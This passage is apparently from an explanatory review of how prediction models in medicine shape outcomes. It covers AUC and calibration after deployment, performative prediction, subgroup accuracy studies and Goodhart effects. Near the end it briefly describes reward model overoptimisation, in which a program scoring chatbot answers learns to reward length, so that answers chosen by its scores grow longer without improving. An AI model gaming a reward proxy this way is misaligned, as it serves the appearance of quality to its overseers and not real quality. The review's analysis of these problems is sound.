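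Under these assumptions, if a treatment helps everyone, a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling only when a hospital uses it to withdraw treatment from people with poor prospects. Hospitals may do this when a treatment is scarce or seems futile.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also checked whether the problem arises only in extreme conditions. They calculated the AUC and the outcomes for about 4,600 combinations of settings in which no single factor changed the odds of the outcome more than 2.5-fold in either direction. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment was beneficial on average, and even when its effect differed little between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The radiotherapy example is not extreme by this standard, since the treatment multiplies the odds of survival by about 2.3 for patients with a fast tumour.

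### What a change in AUC means

A helpful model can lose AUC for the same reason that a harmful one gains it. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients and gives none of them a preventive drug. Forty patients in the high-risk half have a heart attack, as do 10 in the low-risk half. The clinic then uses a model to give the drug to the high-risk half, and heart attacks in that half fall to 20.

AUC before = ½ × (40/50 + 90/150) = 0.70

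AUC after = ½ × (20/30 + 90/170) = 0.60

The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model appears to have got worse. If the drug had cut heart attacks in the high-risk half to 10, the AUC would have been 0.5, no better than chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating". They warn that a hospital watching only the AUC might withdraw a policy that helps its patients, and they raise this possibility about a widely used sepsis model.

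A rise or fall in AUC therefore has no fixed meaning. To interpret it, someone has to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. With both facts, and under the three assumptions, the change in AUC shows whether deployment did harm:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
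| Good, such as survival: treat those most likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good: treat those most likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack: treat those most likely to have it | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad: treat those most likely to have it | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row. It used to treat everyone, so outcomes can have changed only for the patients who lost the treatment. They already had poor predicted survival, and a higher AUC means the gap between them and the others has grown, so they must be doing worse. The heart attack clinic is in the last row, with a falling AUC.

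If the clinic had treated everyone before and then stopped treating its low-risk patients, the AUC would also have fallen, because their heart attack rate would have risen towards the high-risk group's. This time the fall would be a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without proper testing. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

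### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

Calibration may look like a safer metric to monitor than AUC. The radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived under the new policy, so a calibration check would have revealed a problem that the AUC did not show.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a second theorem, about a model that is calibrated on past data and a new policy that treats one group and not the other. The model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome.

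The proof is short. With two groups and two different predictions, being calibrated on past data means that f(x) = μ₀(x) in each group. Being calibrated after deployment means that f(x) = μ₁(x). If both are true, then μ₁(x) = μ₀(x), and the earlier equation gives

(π₁(x) − π₀(x)) × e(x) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either the policy is the same as before or the treatment has no effect.

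A model that stays calibrated has therefore changed nobody's chance of the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre stops treating patients with slow tumours, survival doesn't change and the model stays calibrated, but 100 people avoid the side effects.

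A loss of calibration alone shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. Both the harmful radiotherapy model and the helpful heart attack model lose calibration. The heart attack model predicted a rate of 40% in the high-risk group, but the actual rate was 20%. The direction of the error shows that survival was lower than predicted with the radiotherapy model and that heart attacks were rarer than predicted with the heart attack model. But if a model was calibrated before deployment, comparing its predictions with what happened amounts to comparing outcomes before and after deployment, and a new drug or a change in who comes to the hospital could produce the same difference.

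Van Amsterdam and colleagues see the same weakness in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies recommend monitoring models after deployment, but mostly for predictive performance, which does not protect patients from harmful self-fulfilling models.

### Performative prediction

Similar effects occur outside medicine. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. They call the average loss of a model on the data that arise while it is in use its performative risk:

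PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results when people act on that model. The population depends on which model is used, whereas in ordinary machine learning it stays the same.

Their biased coin example also works with loans. Suppose that when a bank rates every applicant as a 50% risk, 70% of one group and 30% of another default. Suppose also that each percentage point a prediction is above 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2. A model trained on the original data predicts 70% for the riskier group. Once the bank acts on that prediction, 74% of the group defaults. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and the default rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%.

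Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because it has the lowest possible loss on the data it helps to create, so retraining returns the same model. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the population is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any condition fails, retraining may never reach one.

A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In the loan example, the model with the lowest risk predicts that 83% of the riskier group and 17% of the safer group will default. The actual rates are about 77% and 23%, so the model is poorly calibrated. But its Brier score is 0.183, slightly better than the stable model's 0.188, because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. A bank that looked for the best score, allowing for its own influence on defaults,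 would choose a model that makes more of its riskier applicants default.

Retraining can also make harm permanent. If the radiotherapy centre retrains its model on the new data, the prediction for fast tumours drops from 50% to 30%. The model is now calibrated, its AUC is 0.70, and further retraining changes nothing, but the centre still withholds radiotherapy from the people who would benefit. This is consistent with the calibration theorem, which applies to a model that stays the same before and after deployment.

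Performative risk measures how well a model predicts, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without the model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that the theory doesn't include the case of no deployment, so the effect of deploying a model cannot be defined within it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from them, and then asks whether such predictors are valuable.

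*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works in this field and contrasts self-fulfilling predictions with self-negating ones, such as a forecast that a patient will return to hospital, which leads to follow-up care that prevents the return. Retraining causes errors with self-negating predictions as well, because a model retrained on patients whom the follow-up care protected will underestimate the risk for those who don't get it.

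Fybish and Susnjak describe one remedy, a hold-out set of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts, so that their outcomes can be used to retrain it. This may deny some people a treatment that would help them. The review also sorts uses of prediction by how strongly the model affects its own data and how serious the consequences are. Credit scoring ranks high on both. Bail ranks high on consequences but only medium on the model's effect on its data, because a judge makes the final decision. Fybish and Susnjak advise against relying on automatic retraining wherever the consequences are serious, and note that many of the algorithms proposed for these problems have been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

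### How far the theorems reach

Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately kept their setting simple. Real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one and don't always follow a threshold. The researchers leave these cases to future work. They also used no patient data, so they can't show how common harmful self-fulfilling models are. Fybish and Susnjak do report evidence that predictions used in resuscitation decisions have affected patients' survival.

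Harm may be harder to detect in more realistic settings than in the simple case of two groups and a uniform earlier policy. In that case, a model that harms one group also worsens the average, because nobody else's treatment changes. But if a hospital uses a model to move a scarce treatment from one group to another, average survival can improve while survival in the first group falls. Calibration can also hide more harm. Suppose two equally common kinds of patient both have a predicted risk of 40%, and the hospital begins treating them all. If the treatment lowers the risk to 30% for one kind and raises it to 50% for the other, the average risk is still 40%, so the model still looks calibrated.

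Someone who judges models by predictive accuracy could fairly blame the harm in the radiotherapy example on the centre's rule, since the model was correct and does no harm under the opposite rule. But hospitals approve models in order to act on them, and van Amsterdam and colleagues found that models are generally included in care protocols because of their predictive accuracy. If the rule determines whether patients live longer, evidence about the model alone can't justify using the two together.

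The theorems don't apply to decisions that leave the predicted outcome alone, such as whether to take an umbrella in Kleinberg and co-authors' example.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology warned that widespread use of AI in clinical decisions could further marginalise groups who already have poor access to treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how this could happen. If doctors have undertreated a group in the past, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for that group. If doctors then withhold treatment because of those predictions, they will continue the undertreatment that led to the poor outcomes.

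### Predictions for a stated treatment

The radiotherapy centre needed to know each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment. For slow tumours the chance is 70% either way, while for fast tumours it is 50% with treatment and 30% without. Anyone who saw all these figures would know whom to treat. The model supplied only the chance of survival with treatment, and its output was not labelled as assuming treatment.

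In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call estimates of this kind "prediction under interventions". They use examples of models already available to doctors and researchers to explain why models built in the usual ways do not provide these estimates.

A common approach is to include the treatment among the predictors. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years, and its predictors include whether someone takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, with certain blood pressure and cholesterol readings, it gives a risk of 15%. If the user changes only the answer about medication to "no", the estimated risk drops to 11%. It would be a mistake to tell her to stop taking the pills, because people who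 take them are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but isn't recorded in the model.

Another approach is to build the model only from people who had the treatment, or only from people who did not. A review of models that predict outcomes with ECMO found 58 studies, all limited to patients who had received it. The stated main aim of eleven was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Patients already chosen for ECMO may differ from those still being considered for it.

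The last approach is to ignore treatment, so the model predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating people as they did in the past. In one project, researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. The model gave people with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers didn't account for some people in the data starting statins later, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a low risk without statins.

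A doctor who misunderstands which treatment a prediction assumes can make a worse decision. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give the example of a cancer patient whose predicted survival is two months. Intensive therapy might help if the patients in the training data received little treatment, but if they received the strongest treatment available, it may be kinder to spare this patient the suffering. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational doctor who learns about a treatment's effect from such predictions. The model improved decisions in some settings, but a single mistaken initial belief could make outcomes worse than with no model, even though the model had the right form for the data.

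A more direct approach is to predict the benefit of treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts treating people whose risk exceeds a threshold with treating people whose expected benefit exceeds one. If there is no limit on how many people can be treated, the second policy gives the best average outcome. Models that predict risk under one stated treatment fall between predicting risk alone and predicting benefit. They are sometimes enough, because someone with a low risk if left untreated may not need treatment. But knowing that 30% of patients with fast tumours survive untreated does not show whether radiotherapy would help such patients.

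These models are harder to build and to check because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without treatment. Developers need either large randomised trials or records that include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Court records, for instance, would probably omit a defendant's demeanour even if it influenced the judge's decision. Testing has the same difficulty. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) first estimates how long each patient would have survived under the stated treatment, then calculates calibration and discrimination in the usual way. Any errors in those estimates make the scores less reliable.

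### Randomising access to the model

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best evidence that a model is safe to use comes from a cluster-randomised trial. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers can use the model, then compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two groups, including those for whom the model made no difference.

Randomising individual patients would be less informative, because a doctor who saw the model's predictions for some patients might start treating similar patients the same way, which would shrink the difference between the arms. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises doctors needs many doctors as well as many patients.

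In a trial of the radiotherapy model, about 50% of patients would survive if their doctors had the model, compared with about 60% if they did not. The trial would reveal this harm without anyone needing to know its cause, and new drugs or changes in the patient population would affect both arms alike. Yet the AUC would be higher in the arm with the model, at 0.70 compared with 0.60. Because the overall survival rates are averages, the researchers would also need to compare outcomes within groups of patients.

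A trial of a prediction model also tests how doctors, patients and hospitals act on its recommendations. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate three steps: whether the recommendation enters the doctor's decision, what the doctor decides, and whether the patient receives the treatment. Doctors may override the model, patients may refuse treatment, and hospitals may lack capacity. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to define exactly what they are comparing. Researchers could compare care without the model to care in which doctors follow it strictly, or to care in which doctors may depart from it. In either comparison, treatment may or may not always go ahead as planned.

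The share of recommendations that doctors follow doesn't show how their decisions affect survival. Suppose the radiotherapy model makes 200 recommendations and doctors follow 75% of them, overriding the other 50. If they treat 50 of the patients with fast tumours anyway, ten more people survive. If they instead withhold treatment from 50 of the patients with slow tumours, survival doesn't change.

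When a trial is too expensive or otherwise infeasible, researchers may have to rely on routine records, which seldom capture all these steps. A record that a patient received the recommended treatment doesn't show that the model influenced the decision, because the doctor might have chosen the same treatment anyway. Yang and colleagues note that even a risk score stored in the database doesn't prove that a doctor saw it in time.

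Developers also update their models, and running a new trial for each version is rarely feasible. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose using data from an earlier trial to put upper and lower limits on a new model's effect. Suppose a hospital has tested one model for reading chest X-rays in a trial and wants to switch to another. The researchers run the new model on the trial patients' X-rays and check where it agrees with the old one and where each is right.

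The method relies on two main assumptions to reach conclusions about patients' outcomes. The first is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The second is that doctors trust a model more when it performs better on a given type of patient, and that this trust improves outcomes when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Trial data can disprove either assumption but can't prove it. In a partly simulated study, the method gave more informative limits than earlier methods did.

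The method also assumes that a prediction does not affect the true answer. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since the model's prediction does not change whether a patient has pneumonia. The assumption fails for the radiotherapy model, where the prediction helps determine who survives. The method therefore can't extend a trial of one version of such a model to the next version.

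## Does a better average improve every group?

A hospital that replaces its model with one that has a higher average score will want to know whether all its patients gain. The ideal predictor would be the best model for every group, but that does not show whether replacing one imperfect model with another helps every group. Researchers have studied this by training hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and comparing them. The main evidence that a better average helps everyone comes from tests of whether models that do well on data like their training data also do well on data that differs from it.

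### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data against its accuracy on familiar (in-distribution) data.

For most pairs of datasets, plotting models' accuracy on one against their accuracy on the other gave points close to a rising straight line. Among 1,060 models that sort small photographs into ten kinds of object, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. Changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

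The dots line up best when both axes use the probit scale, which stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%. This scale converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose moving to new data lowers every model's score by half a unit on this scale. A model with 84% accuracy on the original data then gets 69% on the new data, and a model with 97.7% gets 93%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

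Miller and colleagues came close to testing accuracy by group in one experiment with models that classified satellite images. They scored each model on later images from whichever region of the world it handled worst. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better in their worst region. The 162 models still lay near a line relating the two accuracies, and that line accounted for 98.4% of the variation.

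A medical dataset was an exception. Models had to detect breast cancer that had spread, using tissue images from several hospitals. The new data came from a hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

Many researchers took the lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. If the leading models had been ahead because of shortcuts, they should have fallen behind on new data where those shortcuts fail, but they mostly did not.

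But accuracy on the new data is also an average, so it can rise while some patients get worse predictions, as in the earlier example of two models and two groups.

### Searching for the exceptions

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such patients with OODSelect, a program that searches the new data for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It uses the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. This correlation is 1 if the dots lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no straight-line trend.

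The search works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same data and record each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Run every model on every new case and record whether it was right.
3. Give each new case a weight between 0 (left out) and 1 (included), and compute each model's accuracy on the included cases.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

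correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

S is the target number of cases in the subset, and λ sets how strictly the search keeps to it. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S. Each time, they used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose among versions of the search, and the last 20% to measure the reported correlation.

They trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal, using four collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They then tested the models on 71,433 new images from another hospital system, in Boston. The correlation was 0.86 over all of these images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

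These two figures are compatible only if the results on the other 16,433 images are very different. When a better model loses one percentage point of accuracy on the 55,000, it must gain more than 3.3 points on the rest for its overall accuracy to rise.

The camera-trap result is similar but smaller. The models identified animals in photographs from three locations, and the new data were 6,122 photographs from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 of them. Photographs in the subset more often showed a partly hidden animal or came from an infrared camera, while the rest tended to look like the training data, such as a bobcat centred in the frame in daylight.

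For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset the researchers reported with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The figures come from their full list of results, which has a weaker correlation for the chest X-ray subset, −0.46. The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| New data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
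|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
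| Camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

PACS gives almost no support to the claim. Models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches, and the search found only 250 sketches, 6% of the total, on which the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those sketches reached −0.30. Even there, the rank correlation was positive. For one of the two hospitals with tissue images, the rank correlation also has the opposite sign to the ordinary correlation, so a few unusual models may explain that hospital's result.

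### What the controls rule out

Anyone who searches through enough cases can find some that make good models look bad. Miller and colleagues had already shown, in a simplified mathematical setting, that someone who knows which models are being tested can choose new data that break the correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the correlation on models not used in the search. When they also used one family of networks for the search and another for the test, the pattern in the chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear. The subset is therefore not just a product of chance errors by particular models.

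A random subset of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample does not produce the reversal. The researchers also tested the X-rays that the most models misclassified, to check whether their selected subsets were merely difficult. In subsets of 30,000, the correlation was 0.26 for the most misclassified X-rays and −0.99 for the selected ones. But in subsets of 7,500, it was −0.44 for the most misclassified X-rays, so difficulty may explain part of the pattern in smaller subsets.

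Mistakes in the labels are harder to rule out. If an X-ray shows disease but is labeled normal, a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. Testing on separate models would not expose this, because they would repeat the pattern. Wrong labels seem unlikely to explain a subset as large as the one found here, but they could contribute to it.

The size of a subset can also mislead, because accuracy within it is another average. If a better model loses ten points on 10,000 images and gains four points on another 20,000, its accuracy on all 30,000 falls slightly, although it improved on two thirds of them. The search can keep enlarging a subset by adding images on which better models improve, until the gains cancel the losses. In the X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for 30,000 images, −0.83 for 50,000 and −0.02 for 60,000. These correlations don't show that better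 models serve 77% of patients worse.

The researchers held back some models for the final test, but no images. Their results show that other models behave the same way on the same X-rays. To find out whether the same problem will affect next year's patients, a hospital would need a description of the subset that it can apply to new patients.

### Whether the subsets are groups of people

Salaudeen and colleagues had records of patients' characteristics and diagnoses for the chest X-rays. The subset differed from the full set by more than chance would explain in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and some diagnoses. The researchers report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest).

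These are useful leads, but the subset is a mixture of patients rather than a recognisable group. In the subset, 68% of X-rays had the label "Pleural Other", which covers less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. A doctor could not use a difference of that size to tell which patients are at risk.

Most of the other datasets had no such records, so the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected pictures apart. For the camera traps, the descriptions included frost and motion blur, which are plausible. For photographs of everyday objects, the descriptions included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers considered the method inconsistent and noted that networks can use patterns that people cannot see or put into words.

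### What a correlation says about one model

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data, as Jarvis (2026) reported in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. This isn't certain, because a correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across hundreds of models, with many exceptions, and the best model may be one of them. The 6% figure comes from the sketches, where the rank correlation was positive.

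A correlation also does not measure the size of the loss. If accuracy on a subset falls steadily from 81% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest, the correlation can be close to −1, even though the strongest model is only one point worse. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know each model's accuracy on the subset.

The pattern also depends on the models tested. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, without training them on any of these tasks. For these models, the correlation on the selected chest X-rays was 0.94, which suggests that the reversal comes from fitting the four training collections closely. But the researchers caution that this doesn't show that vision-language models avoid shortcuts, because both sets of X-rays may have been equally new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

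The experiment does show that a rising line doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts, because the trend can reverse within large subsets of the data. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude in their conference abstract that accuracy on the line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of case, and their results support that.

### Groups named in advance

Choosing the groups beforehand avoids the problems of searching for them. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets, with about 90% of the training cases from a majority group and 10% from a minority. In three datasets, models could learn a shortcut that worked for the majority but not for the minority. In one of these, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, and the minority consisted of pictures that broke this pattern. In the other three datasets, the minority was rare but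 involved no such shortcut.

They plotted each model's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority, and the dots formed an upward-bending curve they called a "moon shape". The curve was slight when the minority was merely rare. With strong shortcuts, accuracy on the minority consistently fell over some ranges as accuracy on the majority rose. In controlled experiments, strengthening the shortcut in the training data made the curve bend more, which confirmed that the shortcut was the cause. Whether a better average helps a minority therefore depends partly on whether models can gain accuracy by using a shortcut that fails for that minority.

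In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied when to stop training a model. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for choosing the stopping point with the choice that would have given the highest worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with that choice.

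| Stop training at the highest | Average of six datasets | CheXpert X-rays | MIMIC-CXR X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 |
| Overall AUC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The loss from choosing models by overall accuracy is large on average but varies widely. It was only 1.9 points on a dataset of cats and dogs.

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on whichever answer the model gets right less often. With two possible answers, it is the lower of sensitivity and specificity, and developers can compute it without knowing anyone's group. Its success suggests that much of the loss comes from models doing poorly on one of the answers across all patients. In this study, a group combines a patient's attribute with the correct answer, such as healthy patients of one race. If healthy patients are rare in the data, a model can reach high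 overall accuracy by calling nearly everyone ill, but it then misclassifies most healthy patients, whatever their race or sex. So the loss of 31 points on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from California, does not measure how much worse one race or sex fares than another.

In the same benchmark, however, worst-group accuracy rose in step with average accuracy when every group had equal weight in the average. An average can therefore be a good guide to accuracy in the worst group if large groups don't dominate it. But as worst-group accuracy rose, the lowest precision tended to fall. Precision is how often a given answer is correct when the model gives it, so a model can miss fewer sick people in its worst group and still raise more false alarms.

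Special training methods, including group distributionally robust optimisation, helped when the model relied on a shortcut or when an answer was rare. They helped little when a group was scarce in the training data, and not at all when it was missing.

### When a model moves to another hospital

A hospital may buy a model because it performed equally well for two groups where its developers tested it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such equality holds elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart, and four ways of dividing patients by age, race and sex. They then tested the models on five X-ray collections from other places.

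In every setting, models with a higher overall AUC in Boston tended to have a higher overall AUC on the new data, but the gap between groups in Boston did not reliably predict the gap on the new data. For the three diseases, the gap was the difference between groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. For the fourth task, recognising a normal X-ray, it was the difference in how often the model called sick patients healthy, which is the same kind of failure.

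In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, the gap in Boston was negatively correlated with the gap elsewhere, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the correlation was only weakly positive. The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a pneumothorax.

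Developers trained one model on X-rays from California, where it wrongly labeled sick women and sick men as healthy at about the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

The study shows that equality between groups at one hospital is weak evidence of equality at another, even when the model's overall performance carries over. It doesn't show that models with a higher overall AUC leave some group worse off at a new hospital, because the gap between groups can grow while both improve. The gap can also shrink because the better-served group gets worse.

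The researchers also looked for a better way to choose a model using only data from the original hospital. Picking a model whose internal features revealed less about patients' age, race or sex led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The researchers caution that removing such information is not always right, since sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

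### Larger and newer models

If group gaps come from too little data, larger models trained on more data might close them. Yang and colleagues found some support for this in *Change is Hard*. They first trained image models on one of three general collections of pictures, then on the task itself. Worst-group accuracy was consistently higher with larger and more diverse collections.

Recent work on medical images is less encouraging about errors at the decision threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models by adding a simple classifier for each of 13 findings to each of nine publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Some of the encoders were foundation models, which developers train on large, general datasets for use in many tasks. The researchers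 compared racial groups within each of two hospitals.

None of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 of them had a significant difference in false positive rate. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models had such a difference, and the median was six.

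Both results can be true because the AUC doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If a model scores everyone in one group ten points higher than similar patients in another, the AUC within each group stays the same, but at a shared threshold the higher-scoring group has more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases, so neither group is clearly better off.

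The pattern did not depend on the choice of encoder. It appeared again in 299 further models, some built on encoders trained with equal numbers of patients from each race, and others on an untrained encoder with random settings. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test a remedy. Their finding about AUC does not prove equality, because a real difference can be too small to detect in groups of a few hundred patients.

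*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a foundation model for brain scans had broadly similar AUCs across age, sex and race. The main differences were between scanner makers, one of which dominated the training data. But comparing AUCs would not reveal differences in false alarms like those Lotfinia and colleagues found.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) compares models that write reports on chest X-rays. Several general and medical models, including versions of Google's MedGemma, had small gaps between demographic groups but wrote much worse reports overall than the leading models. A small gap does not help patients if every group gets a poor report. The paper's own training method reduced the gaps while keeping overall quality close to the best model's, so reducing gaps does not always conflict with keeping quality high.

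### What would settle the question

On current evidence, a higher average often brings gains for many groups, but it does not guarantee a gain for any particular group, especially when a shortcut works for most patients and fails for the rest. A decisive study would name the groups before testing, perhaps starting with the patients with pleural conditions identified in the chest X-rays. It would collect new images from several hospitals, with carefully checked diagnoses and enough patients in each group to detect a harmful change.

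The researchers would then compare models in the order a hospital might adopt them, each with a higher average than the last. They would record missed cases and false alarms for every group at the threshold the hospital uses. Hospitals could usually trust the average if almost every replacement left all groups at least as well off, but not if the same group did worse at one hospital after another while the average rose.

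## Does optimising a metric make it fail?

If a group does worse as overall accuracy rises, accuracy may have been a poor guide to that group's treatment from the start. Or it may have been a good guide until developers optimised it, by training models or searching through many of them to get the highest score. Goodhart's law explains only the second case. In that case, a hospital may be able to make the metric useful again by searching less hard, but this won't fix a metric that was always a poor guide.

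### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy people use for it. They distinguish four kinds, and each can occur when a hospital chooses a model for its accuracy:

- A regressional effect occurs because a high score partly reflects error in the measurement. If a hospital tests 100 models on the same few hundred patients and takes the most accurate, the winner is probably a good model, but it probably also had luck with those patients.
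- An extremal effect occurs when a search reaches scores outside the range in which people observed the relationship. Suppose one person in ten has a disease and that, among models with accuracies of 70% to 85%, the more accurate ones find more cases. A developer who pushes accuracy towards 90% may end up with a model that flags almost nobody.
- A causal effect occurs when the user's own action breaks the relationship. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improves accuracy on past photographs. If a clinic runs the model before a doctor has examined the patient, there is no ink.
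- An adversarial effect comes from someone with a different goal. A supplier who knows that a hospital will buy the most accurate model could test its product mainly on patients who are obviously healthy or obviously ill.

These effects often occur together, and researchers do not always use the names consistently. Manheim and Garrabrant call an effect causal only if someone intervenes in the system, as the clinic does by putting the model ahead of the doctor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term to selection without intervention. Its example is a program that scores a chatbot's answers in place of human judges. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the program may learn to reward length, and choosing answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

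### Metric, goal and discrepancy

A simple equation makes the regressional case exact:

M = G + ξ

A model's score on the metric is M = G + ξ, where G is its value on the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. M then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.
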